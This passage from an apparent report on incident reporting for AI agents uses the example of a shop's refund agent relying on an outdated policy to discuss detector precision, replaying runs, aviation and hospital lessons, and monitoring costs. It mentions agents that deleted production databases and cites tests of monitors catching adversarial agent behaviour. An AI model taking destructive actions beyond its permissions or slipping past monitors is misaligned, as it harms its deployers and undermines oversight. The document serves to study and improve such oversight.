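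The tuned detector also looked worse against the human labels, with a precision of about 45%, although 25 anomalous runs are too few for a precise estimate. It was trained on a language model's labels and probably learned some of that model's mistakes. The researchers add that they chose the detector version using the larger test set, so the 66% may be somewhat optimistic.

Its recall also varied by type. It flagged 188 of the 202 runs in which the agent continued without a necessary capability, but only 17 of the 33 in which the agent committed itself on weak evidence, the type closest to a wrong assumption. The 81% average is therefore a poor guide to how many unchecked guesses it would find.

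### What happens when errors are rare

A detector's precision depends on how common errors are, and most deployers will hope that errors are rarer in their own runs than in a test set. Precision also depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal runs that the detector flags by mistake. The tuned detector flagged 164 of 2,255 normal runs, or 7.3%.

In 1,000 runs with the same mix as the test set, 148 are anomalous and 852 are normal. The detector flags 81.3% of the anomalous runs (about 120) and 7.3% of the normal ones (about 62). Of these roughly 182 flags, about two-thirds are correct.

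Now suppose only 10 runs in 1,000 are anomalous. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, the detector flags about 8 of them, along with about 72 of the 990 normal runs. Someone would have to read about 80 runs to find 8 real problems, and the other two would go unflagged.

In general:

precision = (recall × error rate) / (recall × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate))

| Anomalous runs per 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Total flags | Precision |
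|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 120 | 62 | 182 | 66% |
| 50 | 41 | 69 | 110 | 37% |
| 10 | 8 | 72 | 80 | 10% |
| 1 | About 1 | 73 | About 73 | 1% |

An untuned detector does much worse. GPT-5.4 mistakenly flagged about 35% of normal runs, so if 10 of every 1,000 runs were anomalous, it would produce around 350 flags to catch the same 8.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 7.3% to about 0.8% for half of the flags to be right at that error rate. No detector in the study came close to this on the larger test set. Even a detector that caught every error would have a precision of only 12% if its false-alarm rate stayed at 7.3%, so when errors are rare, deployers should reduce false alarms before trying to improve recall.

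The assumption that the rates stay the same may well be wrong. A company's routine work could be easier to judge than a benchmark, or the company could have unusual procedures that look suspicious to an outsider. The company can check this assumption by having people label a random sample of its runs.

That sample should include runs that the detector didn't flag, because otherwise nobody will learn which errors it misses. But a small sample can easily miss them too. In the example with 10 anomalous runs, two of the 920 unflagged runs contain an error. If the shop checked 100 of those 920 at random, it would miss both errors about four times in five.

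The arithmetic is also a reason to use checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. Comparing policy versions, for example, produces a false alarm only when the register is wrong. The shop can compare versions for every run and use the model only on those with large payments or other high-risk actions. If errors are more common in those runs, a larger share of the model's flags will be right.

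### Re-running from an earlier step

Reading a trace can suggest a cause, which the investigator can test by restoring the agent and its environment to the state just before the suspected error, changing one thing, and letting the agent continue. If the failure disappears, what the investigator changed probably contributed to the failure.

Wang, Xie and Huo corrected the step that the annotators had marked in 30 of their 102 failed coding runs, then resumed the agent from there. All 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, but it doesn't prove that they were the earliest or the only cause, because a correction at a later step might also have made the same run succeed.

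There is also an element of luck, since an agent may make different choices each time it runs. A single success after a correction could have happened without it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, deal with this by continuing each run many times from the same point. They define the value of a point as the agent's chance of success from there:

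V(hₜ) = probability of success, given the history hₜ up to step t and the remaining number of steps

The loss at step t is then V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). If the agent succeeds in 9 of 32 attempts started just before a step but in none of 32 started just after it, the step seriously reduced its chance of success. This happened in a run on the plotting library Matplotlib, where a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The search was an innocuous command that someone reading the log could easily skip.

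Shen and colleagues measured 47 failed coding runs in this way and compared the results with the answers of four language models given the traces. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. At about two-thirds of the steps the models picked, that chance hadn't fallen at all. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

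A human annotator did better on the successful runs, flagging only one of 10. But when the researchers tested 10 of the steps this person had blamed in failed runs, they found no loss at 5. So the problem isn't limited to language models. The step that affects the outcome can look like routine reading, and a step that looks like a mistake can have no effect.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measurement. In simulations, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time, and came within three steps 47% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, there was also no single turning point, because the agent's chances declined over several steps. A form that asks for one onset step would force the investigator to choose among them, so it would be better for the form to allow a range.

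The method has practical limits too:

- It took an average of 331 continuations to analyse one failed run.
- The researchers could restore only 74% of the runs they tried, even with isolated software environments, because some commands gave different output each time.
- It works only if the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Just 21 of the 150 tasks met the researchers' standard for this.
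- The result applies to one agent with a particular limit on its number of steps. A different model might recover from the same point.

Yeh and colleagues call this sort of intervention impractical in most settings because it needs extra runs and an environment that can be simulated again at every step. That is a fair objection to searching a whole trace, but a deployer with a specific suspicion can do something that takes much less work.

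The shop, for example, suspects the old policy and the wording of the approval limit. It could restore the refund run to just before the policy lookup, connect the agent to a fake payment system, and try every combination of the two policies and two wordings. If the suspicions are right, the results should look like this:

| | Limit worded as "refunds above $250" | Limit worded as "total refund above $250" |
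|---|---|---|
| Version 3 of the policy | The agent pays $480 without asking | The agent asks for approval |
| Version 4 of the policy | The agent refuses | The agent refuses |

Trying each of the four combinations twenty times would take 80 short runs. The test doesn't depend on the agent's written reasons, so it would work even if the agent had never mentioned the approval limit.

In the bottom row, the agent with version 4 refuses because the request is late, so the wording of the limit makes no visible difference. If the shop replaced only the policy and repeated the test, it might conclude that it had fixed everything. To see whether the agent still misunderstands the limit, the shop would have to try a $480 request made within 14 days.

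## What can near-miss reporting in other industries teach?

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other companies.

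Both crews acted on a false belief about how low they could safely fly, but only the first was lucky enough to avoid an accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to collect reports of near misses like the first one. The system started operating in April 1976, and other industries often treat it as the model for their own.

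### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA pays for the system, but NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, runs it and can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' and aircraft owners' association AOPA, gives the FAA's reason for this arrangement, which is that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles" would have discouraged people from trusting the program.

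NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation that is able to fix it.
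3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for full analysis. They may phone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroys the original.
5. The analysed report goes into a public database.

Reports about crimes and accidents are an exception, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names still attached.

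Reporters also get limited protection from penalties. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if they sent NASA a report within 10 days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the pilot's first that the FAA had found in five years. The FAA can't use the report itself as evidence, but it can act on what it learns from other sources.

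NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. The more than 2.3 million reports received since 1976 have led to about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Some alerts prompt a fix to the source of a false belief. At Los Angeles airport, a painted X marking closed pavement was hard to see in bad weather. The airport said it would enlarge and move the X to keep pilots from mistaking the area for one in use. In another case, an FAA office found that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and it arranged a correction.

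NASA has no power to order such fixes, and it can't study every report closely. The news organisation InvestigateWest said in an older article that only 20% of reports were fully processed, at a time when the system's funding had been flat since 1997. NASA also concedes that nobody can know which accidents the system prevented. The case for the system rests mostly on examples of fixes and on people's continued use of it.

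### Why hospitals got less from the same idea

Hospitals took up incident reporting partly because it had worked in aviation. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm suffered by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. In 61% of the harm events, staff saw nothing they thought they should report.

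A follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found some improvement. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals captured 94 of 266 harm events, or 35%, and missed 49%. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the remaining 16% had been captured. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe events than temporary ones. The rise from 14% overstates the improvement, because the later study counted every kind of surveillance and the earlier one counted only incident reports. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%.

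Few of the captured events led to changes. Of the 48 that the inspectors had enough information about, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

England, by contrast, had plenty of reports. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* notes that the national system, set up in 2003, had collected over 4 million, while ASRS had collected about 1.25 million over a much longer period. Yet long-term studies offered little evidence that care had become safer. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae argues that healthcare misunderstood or left out basic parts of the aviation model. A summary of the article hosted by Patient Safety Learning gives the complaint as "we collect too much and do too little", meaning that hospitals built forms, categories and databases but neglected investigation.

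In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, 52 healthcare workers described shortcomings in how their employers processed reports. They complained most often that reports rarely led to concrete changes, and also that reporters never heard what had happened. Fear of blame came up less often, although people who were afraid to report may not have been in the sample.

As Healthcare IT News' *Another Look* puts it, aviation doesn't need a reporting system for crashes because "they appear on CNN". Aviation's ASRS can therefore concentrate on near misses, while hospitals also need their systems to find harm that nobody has noticed. A shop with a refund agent is in the same position as a hospital, because it may be as unaware of a mistaken $480 refund as of a harmless mistake.

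### Is there a fixed ratio between near misses and accidents?

The best-known argument for studying near misses comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he wrote that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Managers often concluded that reducing small events would reduce serious ones in proportion.

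Later critics could not find the records behind these figures, and ratios vary with the kind of accident and with what people count. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a review of nine safety-critical industries, repeat an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm. They also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm, a ratio of harmless to harmful events of only about four to one. Both findings support the claim that harmless events are more common than harmful ones, but not a fixed ratio that would apply to AI agents.

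Even if an industry's overall ratio were stable, it would be a poor guide to what to fix. In the earlier example of two equally common errors, one caused harm once in every 1,000 occurrences and the other once in every 10. A deployer who eliminated the first would cut near misses by 53% but harm by only 1%.

After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, a review panel found that the company had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refining processes were safe, although preventing injuries such as slips and falls does little to prevent an explosion.

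The argument from shared causes still holds. In 1974, one flight crew missed a mountain after making the same mistake that later led another crew to hit it, so investigating the first flight could have prevented the accident. A near miss is worth studying if the same error could have done harm, whatever the ratio of near misses to accidents.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest the rate of near-miss reporting as one indicator of whether an organisation can still correct its errors. The rate is a reasonable indicator of openness, but it could rise because errors have become more common or because people have become better at finding them. If the shop starts comparing policy versions in June, its reported near misses will jump that month, and a manager who treats the jump as bad news will encourage staff to turn the comparison off.

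### Choices that nine industries have made

Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few reporting systems both help people learn from mistakes and hold someone accountable for them. A system for learning needs people to volunteer information, and they are unlikely to volunteer it to someone who may fine them.

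Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. But gaps in the wording can weaken a mandate. Where a state exempted encrypted data, some companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. A duty to report "reliance on a superseded document" would have a similar gap, because a wiki page can be badly out of date even if no one has written a replacement.

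A neutral body that cannot punish anyone wins trust more easily than a regulator, but that trust isn't enough to make a reporting system succeed. NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), also runs a confidential system for American railways and mentions it in an anniversary newsletter as a sign of ASRS's influence. Wei and Heim count the railway system as a failure because only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. They attribute ASRS's success partly to the FAA's early work with the aviation industry. AI developers compete fiercely and share little about their models, so they may behave more like the railway companies.

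People who fear reprisals report less, but a fully anonymous report leaves nobody to ask for more information. NASA therefore keeps the reporter's contact details only until an analyst no longer needs them. Companies that report under a legal duty usually have to give their names.

A reporting system needs people to investigate reports and people with the authority to make changes. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, transport has investigative boards that look for root causes and turn their findings into safety measures. CSET recommends a similar independent agency for significant AI incidents. A board could investigate a handful of serious cases a year, but deployers' own staff would have to investigate near misses.

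In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. Some firms keep less documentation because they expect opponents to use it in litigation. Missing records would be especially damaging for AI agents, since nobody can reconstruct an agent's false belief without a trace. One compromise would be to protect the near-miss report and its analysis but leave the underlying trace available to courts, much as the FAA may still act on evidence from other sources.

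### What transfers to agents

A pilot has to decide to file a report, but an agent's harness can record every run, whether or not anyone thinks something went wrong, so a deployer doesn't have to rely on busy people to fill in forms. Some hospitals have also automated part of their reporting. At The Ottawa Hospital, rules called e-triggers create incident records automatically, according to Patient Safety Learning's *I'm going to Datix you*. A rule might look for patients who return to the emergency department within three days, for example. A clinician then answers a few questions to decide whether the case needs an investigation.

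The shop could do the same whenever its agent reads a policy that is no longer in force. Its rule would apply before any customer had received a wrong refund, whereas the Ottawa rule in this example applies only after something has happened to a patient.

Automatic capture doesn't remove the fear of blame, because the trace of an agent's false belief is often evidence of a person's mistake. Somebody forgot to withdraw version 3, and somebody let the agent make payments without regular checks. These people can't stop the harness from recording the run, but they can decline to investigate it, call it a one-off or set the logging to keep less. The shop could borrow the FAA's terms and promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake reported within 10 days of discovering it. It would do better to drop the FAA's condition about the previous five years, since someone who maintains 200 documents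 will let more than one go out of date.

Firms also have reason to fear reporting. After PocketOS lost its database, its founder publicly accused the hosting company of negligence and contacted lawyers. A company on either side of such a dispute would think hard before telling outsiders candidly what its staff had wrongly believed.

Removing identities is also harder for agent failures than for aviation incidents. A pilot's report is a short narrative, and an analyst can delete the names and flight numbers. An agent's trace may contain customers' messages, internal rules and file names, and an unusual case may identify the company even without these. NASA can destroy the original report because the narrative contains the lesson, but somebody may need an agent's full trace later to test a different explanation. The deployer could therefore keep the trace and send only an edited account to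 a neutral body, which could remove any remaining identifying details and destroy the original account, as NASA does with pilots' reports.

The strongest new reason for sharing reports is that many deployers use copies of the same model. Suppose a model misreads ambiguous approval limits once in 10,000 runs. A deployer with 1,000 runs a month would see this about once in ten months and might dismiss it as a fluke. A thousand such deployers would together see it about 100 times a month. If the developer can correct the tendency, one update could help all of them, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots.

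No one knows how often this happens. Several of the publicly reported database losses involved Anthropic's models and may have involved confusion between test and production systems. But those models are popular with programmers, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Copies of a model also behave differently under different instructions and harnesses. The outdated returns policy is specific to the shop, so other companies would learn little from it beyond the value of checking versions.

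### A threshold for near misses of belief

NASA invites people to report anything that seems worth reporting, however minor. A deployer with automatic triggers needs a stricter rule, or it will soon have more records than anyone can read. An event could count as a near miss of belief if it meets three conditions:

- The agent relied on a false belief when it chose an action or gave advice.
- With the tools and permissions it had, the same belief could have led it to do harm.
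- Only luck or a safeguard prevented the harm.

The third condition leaves room for speculation, because a reviewer can imagine almost anything going wrong. The reviewer should therefore name a single, ordinary change that would have led to harm. The shop can reasonably call a change ordinary if its records from the past three months contain a similar case. If customers often ask for refunds between day 15 and day 30, it was luck that the customer of 10 June asked on day 9.

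The table applies the conditions to the refund agent.

| Case | Relied on a false belief? | Could have done harm? | What prevented harm | Near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 10 June the agent refunds $100 on day 9 under the old policy | Yes | Yes, by paying a late refund | Luck: the customer asked early | Yes |
| On 24 June it refuses a refund on day 35 under the old policy | Yes | Yes | Luck: both policies rule it out | Yes |
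| A clerk stops the $480 payment | Yes | Yes | A safeguard | Yes |
| The agent opens version 3 only to find the postal address for returns, which is still correct | No | Yes | Nothing went wrong | No, but the old file is a hazard |
| It expects a 30-day window, then reads version 4 and refuses | No, it corrected itself first | Yes | Its own check | No |
| It guesses that the window is 14 days, and is right | No, the belief was true | Yes | The guess was correct | No |
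| A test copy with a fake payment system pays a late refund | Yes | No | No real money was involved | No |

The rule works well for most of these cases. It also excludes many of the small errors that coding agents make and fix in successful runs, because a wrong command in an isolated test folder can't hurt anyone.

One of its two weaknesses is that it doesn't count the lucky guess in the sixth row, which is about as dangerous as a wrong one. The agent's list of assumptions would catch some lucky guesses, but the shop should count them separately.

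The other weakness is the volume of reports. Every refund decision that the agent based on version 3 after 1 June would qualify, and there could be hundreds. The shop needs only one record for the false belief, with the source, the dates and the number of runs affected. NASA does something similar when it combines several reports about one event. The number of runs helps the shop set priorities, since an old policy that influenced 400 decisions deserves attention before one that influenced two.

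### Agents that report on other agents

The best evidence of some errors is in another party's system. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent's deployer would not see the effect of a harmful message on another company's agent. They suggest that agents that interact with many others could become a valuable source of incident reports. Those agents could be the only source of reports about an agent that someone runs on their own computer, where no company monitors it.

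Suppose a wholesaler's agent asks the shop's agent about returns and is told "30 days, under version 3". If the wholesaler's agent has version 4, it can report the mismatch, but it can't tell whether the shop's agent read an old file, relied on an old note or invented the answer. So a useful report would quote the message and the conflicting document, and leave the shop to find the cause.

Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake. If both read the $250 limit as applying to each item, neither will find anything to report. An agent from a different developer would probably be more likely to notice the mistake, though models trained on similar material may share some errors.

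If reports take little effort to file, many may be spurious. Chan and colleagues warn of floods of such reports, including ones that attackers send to distract regulators from real incidents. They suggest that linking an agent to an identified person or company might help. Honest mistakes would also add up, since even a small false-alarm rate would produce many false reports across millions of conversations. A recipient could accept only reports that include a quotation and a document that software can compare. This would work better for stale guidance than for wrong assumptions, which often have no document to compare.

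### Who should receive each report

People tend to report a problem to whoever they dealt with directly. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, consumers who had trouble with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. A customer who gets the wrong refund will likewise write to the shop, even if the fault lies in the AI model, and the shop then has to decide who else should know.

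| Recipient | When to send it | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| The team that runs the agent | Always | The full record and trace |
| The owner of the document | The source was old, wrong or ambiguous | The passage, the version and the number of runs affected |
| The developer of the model, or the supplier of a tool | The error recurs with correct documents, or the tool behaves in a way users don't expect | A short test case with invented customer details |
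| Other firms, through a neutral body | Others could make the same error, and a warning would help them | The general pattern, without names |

Most reports should stop at the first or second row. The shop, for example, can replace version 3 without telling anyone outside. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* summarises an argument that reporting systems are overwhelmed by the number of reports and that focusing on local learning would solve many of their problems. Nuclear power has formal levels of reporting, and the International Atomic Energy Agency generally expects a country to have its own national system before it joins the international one. The national system can then pass on only what other countries could use.

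Before sending a case to the developer, the shop should rerun it with the current policy and a clearly worded limit. If the error disappears, the developer has little to fix. If it persists, the test case is more useful to the developer than the original trace and contains no customer data.

The last row is the hardest to implement, because a neutral body can't offer a company the FAA's bargain unless regulators agree to it. Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that no existing mechanism committed governments or industry to respond to the incidents that public AI databases collect. Until that changes, firms that share a model or a hosting service could form smaller groups and agree on confidentiality by contract. PocketOS might have benefited from such a group, since another customer of its hosting company had discovered the gap in the recovery period eleven days before the accident.

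Whoever receives a report should reply to it. Hospital staff who never got replies came to doubt that anybody was reading their reports. If a clerk flags an outdated policy document and its owner replaces it, a one-line message telling the clerk takes almost no effort.

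## Is it worth the cost?

The main expense in keeping these records is staff time. Storing a trace costs a fraction of a cent and a cheap model can read one for little more, but a person has to review whatever the model flags. Whether that review is worthwhile depends mostly on how much a typical error costs the deployer and how many repeats one correction prevents. A deployer can estimate the loss from its own accounts, but there is very little evidence on how many repeats a correction prevents.

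### What the records cost

Langfuse, which sells trace storage, charges for each trace, each step within it and each evaluation score. Langfuse's *Pricing* lists paid plans that include 100,000 of these units a month, with the next 900,000 costing $8 per 100,000. The refund run of 21 June would use about ten units, including entries for the assumptions and the escalation check, so storing it would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The free plan covers about 5,000 such runs a month but shows only the last 30 days.

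A deployer with a million such runs a month would pay about $700 on top of the plan's price. Other vendors may charge more. Langfuse prices a sample workload of 500,000 traces a month at $621 on its own service and $3,895 on LangSmith, a competing service. Langfuse has an interest in this comparison, but even the higher price is less than a cent per trace.

The cost of monitoring depends heavily on the model. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word (unrelated to access tokens like the one at PocketOS). Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists a small model at $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million of output, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a much more capable model at $8 and $40, which is 80 times as much.

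*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compared a monitor that examines every action with one that examines only the actions a first filter picks out. The table combines the paper's results with current prices and ten minutes of human review per flag.

| | Every action | Selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
| Approximate cost per 1,000 runs with Haiku 5.5 | $5 | $2 |
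| Approximate cost per 1,000 runs with Fable 5.2 | $400 | $130 |
| Share of unsafe runs caught | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Share of safe runs flagged by mistake | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Flags per 1,000 runs, if 10 are unsafe | 125 | 66 |
| Human review time | 21 hours | 11 hours |

With a cheap model, the selective monitor saves about $3 in tokens and ten hours of review, but misses about one more unsafe run in 1,000. False alarms therefore matter much more than token costs. The experiment tested adversarial behaviour, so detection rates may differ for honest mistakes.

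Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of the agents themselves. This is plausible if the monitor is as expensive to run as the agent or rereads the whole trace at every step. Suppose a run has 50 messages of 500 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once processes 25,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole trace after every message processes 637,500. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives the general formula and notes that the gap is usually smaller in practice because monitors don't have to check after every message.

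A team that only wants to choose runs for later review can wait until each run ends to judge it. In tests for *MCAIR* (2026), a model that judged a complete run used about 5,000 tokens and took one to three seconds. Anthropic also halves its prices for work that can wait for batch processing.

Investigators can save more by shortening the logs that a model has to read. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a system that shortened logs by about 80% by keeping only timestamps and message content. An organization would have to use such a filter carefully, since it could remove the document version numbers.

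Having the agent list its assumptions is also cheap. If the refund agent's input is 10,000 tokens and its list is 150, the extra step costs about 9 cents with Fable 5.2, or less than a cent if the model can reuse input it has already processed. Interruptions are a bigger drawback, because each unchecked assumption may lead to a question for staff.

Incident reporting has also taken a lot of staff time in hospitals. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015), a review of hospital studies, quotes an estimate that completing incident forms took the equivalent of 1,184 full-time employees in Britain's National Health Service. An agent's harness can fill in much of the form, but it can't investigate the incident.

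### Privacy and legal exposure

Ezell and colleagues advise deployers to balance the need for complete logs against storage costs and privacy. Because storage is so cheap, privacy is the better reason to keep less. A trace of a refund contains a customer's purchases and messages, and a monitor from another company may create a second copy. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default, with exceptions for eligible customers.

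A deployer may also have more data than it realises. On Langfuse's 90-day plan, records older than 90 days are hidden, but Langfuse still stores them and restores access if the deployer upgrades. Permanent deletion is a separate setting that only the more expensive plans offer. A shop that mistook hidden records for deleted ones could tell its customers that it had deleted their messages when it hadn't.

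Courts and regulators can demand records too. If the shop's software flagged version 3 of the returns policy on 10 June and nobody withdrew it until August, an opponent could use the log to argue that the shop knew about the problem. In another dispute, the same log might protect the shop by showing that its agent had read the current policy. The calculation below leaves out both possibilities because they are hard to price, but a company that expects lawsuits should include them.

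### What the records could save

Better records can make diagnosis faster. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, tested a tool that shows a coding agent's trace as a diagram with steps users can open. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what had happened in a run or what had gone wrong. With the diagram, they got 95% right and took an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with ordinary logs.

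That is a large improvement, but it was measured on short questions that the tool's own designers wrote. *AgentStepper* (2026) tested a different tool for inspecting agents' runs, and its users scored a median of 67% on a comprehension task, compared with 64% for a control group. Even if a good display saved a minute on each of the 80 flags per 1,000 runs, the shop would save only 80 minutes.

Correcting a document is potentially worth much more, because every agent that reads it benefits from the next run onwards. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system for making such corrections. It starts with a conversation in which a user was dissatisfied, works backwards through the trace to the likely source of the error, then opens that source and proposes a change for a person to approve.

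The researchers tested it on 60 synthetic traces. In 24 of them the source was outdated; for example, an approval threshold had fallen from $50,000 to $25,000, but the agent's instructions still gave the old figure. The system proposed the right kind of change to the right file in 82% of all cases. For faults in the knowledge base, opening the file raised the share of cases where the system chose correctly between updating a page and creating one from 33% to 83%.

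Zhao, Misra and Pandey developed the system for a real company's agents but could not publish data from those agents, so the 82% figure measures how often it proposed the right correction for invented faults. The figure doesn't measure how many later errors those corrections would prevent.

Knowing the cause of a failure can also help an agent avoid repeating it. *LEAF* (2026) restarted robot-controlling agents after failed attempts and found that they recovered better when told the hidden cause than when told only that they had failed. Weaker models often still failed because they made new mistakes in moving the robot. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) gave software-repair agents an automatic diagnosis of each bug. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the model cost per repaired bug fell by 42%, but each diagnosis took a median of 40 minutes of machine time. Whether a diagnosis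 saves money overall depends on how often someone reuses it.

Yan and colleagues built a system that turned corrections into written advice, which the agent then used on 20 new coding tasks. The corrections came from an automatic test that imitated a user's feedback. The average cost fell by 15.5%, or about a fifth of a cent per task, so the saving would matter only to a deployer with a great many tasks. The share of tasks solved rose from 65% to 68%, a difference small enough to be chance.

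### Does incident reporting reduce harm?

The evidence from other fields is weak. Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed 43 hospital studies and found that reporting often changed how staff worked. They found little evidence that patients did better as a result, and no strong evidence that reporting systems detect errors better than other methods. In an Australian intensive care unit, incident reports revealed more preventable problems than a review of medical records and took fewer resources. But in an English hospital, the medical records contained several kinds of serious event that nobody had reported.

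Some individual results are encouraging. In one study, medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year after reports led staff to have two people check each prescription. A cancer department in Chicago introduced checklists and pauses before radiation treatment, and errors involving the wrong patient, site or dose fell significantly. But many of the studies only describe improvement work in one department, and the reviewers chose them for relevance without screening them for quality. Something else may have caused the improvements.

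Outside hospitals, identity theft complaints fell after laws required companies to disclose data breaches. But those disclosures also warned the people affected and embarrassed the companies, which a private log of an agent's errors doesn't do. The evidence for aviation's reporting system is mostly examples.

Incident reporting may work better for agents than for hospitals, because a hospital that changes a guideline has to persuade hundreds of people to follow it, while a shop that replaces a policy file immediately changes what its agent reads. But this is an argument by analogy, and any forecast of incidents averted is a guess until a deployer has its own data.

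### A break-even calculation

Over a month, the records pay for themselves if:

L × N > F + K × t × w

The records break even when N, the number of incidents they avert, equals (F + K × t × w) / L. Here F is the fixed cost, K is the number of flags, t is the hours needed to review one flag, w is the reviewer's hourly wage, and L is the average loss per incident.

Suppose a detector produces 80 flags per 1,000 runs, as in the earlier example where 10 runs in 1,000 contained an error. Reviewing the flags at ten minutes each would take about 13 hours. All the inputs below are illustrative.

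| | Small deployer | Large deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per month | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fixed cost | $200 | $20,000 |
| Flags | 80 | 80,000 |
| Review time | 13.3 hours | 13,333 hours |
| Review cost at $40 an hour | $533 | $533,333 |
| Total cost | $733 | $553,333 |
| Loss per incident | $480 | $480 |
| Incidents to avert | 1.5 | 1,153 |

The small deployer's fixed cost is mostly five hours of staff time to keep a register of current documents. The large deployer's fixed cost also includes storage and a cheap monitor. If the large deployer used Fable 5.2 to examine every action, its bill would rise by about $400,000.

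Being larger helps a deployer only a little, because the number of flags grows with the number of runs. The large deployer has to prevent 1.2 incidents per 1,000 runs, compared with 1.5 for the small one. The large deployer would also need more than 80 full-time reviewers, which few companies would agree to.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Small deployer must avert | Large deployer must avert |
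|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1,153 |
| Halve the fixed cost | 1.3 | 1,132 |
| Cut the flags to 16 per 1,000 runs | 0.6 | 264 |
| Reduce the loss to $96 | 7.6 | 5,764 |
| Raise the loss to $48,000 | 0.015 | 12 |

Whether the records are worth their cost depends mainly on the loss per incident, because its plausible values vary so much. A late refund of $480 costs the shop only $96 if it can resell the returned goods for 80% of their price. At that loss, the shop would have to avert nearly one incident for each of the eight real errors the detector finds to break even. If an incident costs $48,000, perhaps because it stops the business for several days, the records pay for themselves by averting one every five and a half years.

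The number of flags is the most important cost. If there were sixteen flags per 1,000 runs, half would be correct, but that would require a much better detector than the one assumed here.

The number of incidents averted is the least certain input. By the time a reviewer finds a wrong refund, the shop has usually paid it, so the benefit comes from preventing the next one. If ten customers a month ask for refunds after the window has closed, withdrawing version 3 averts ten wrong refunds a month, which exceeds the break-even number even at $96 each. But the shop could have found version 3 by comparing version numbers, without reading any of the 80 flags. With only the $200 fixed cost to recover, it would need to avert about two such refunds a month to break even.

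### Would limits on actions be enough?

A sceptic could accept all these figures and still say that the money should go elsewhere. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent can do harm only through an action.
2. A deployer can limit dangerous actions, require a person to confirm them, or make them reversible.
3. These controls work whatever the agent believes.

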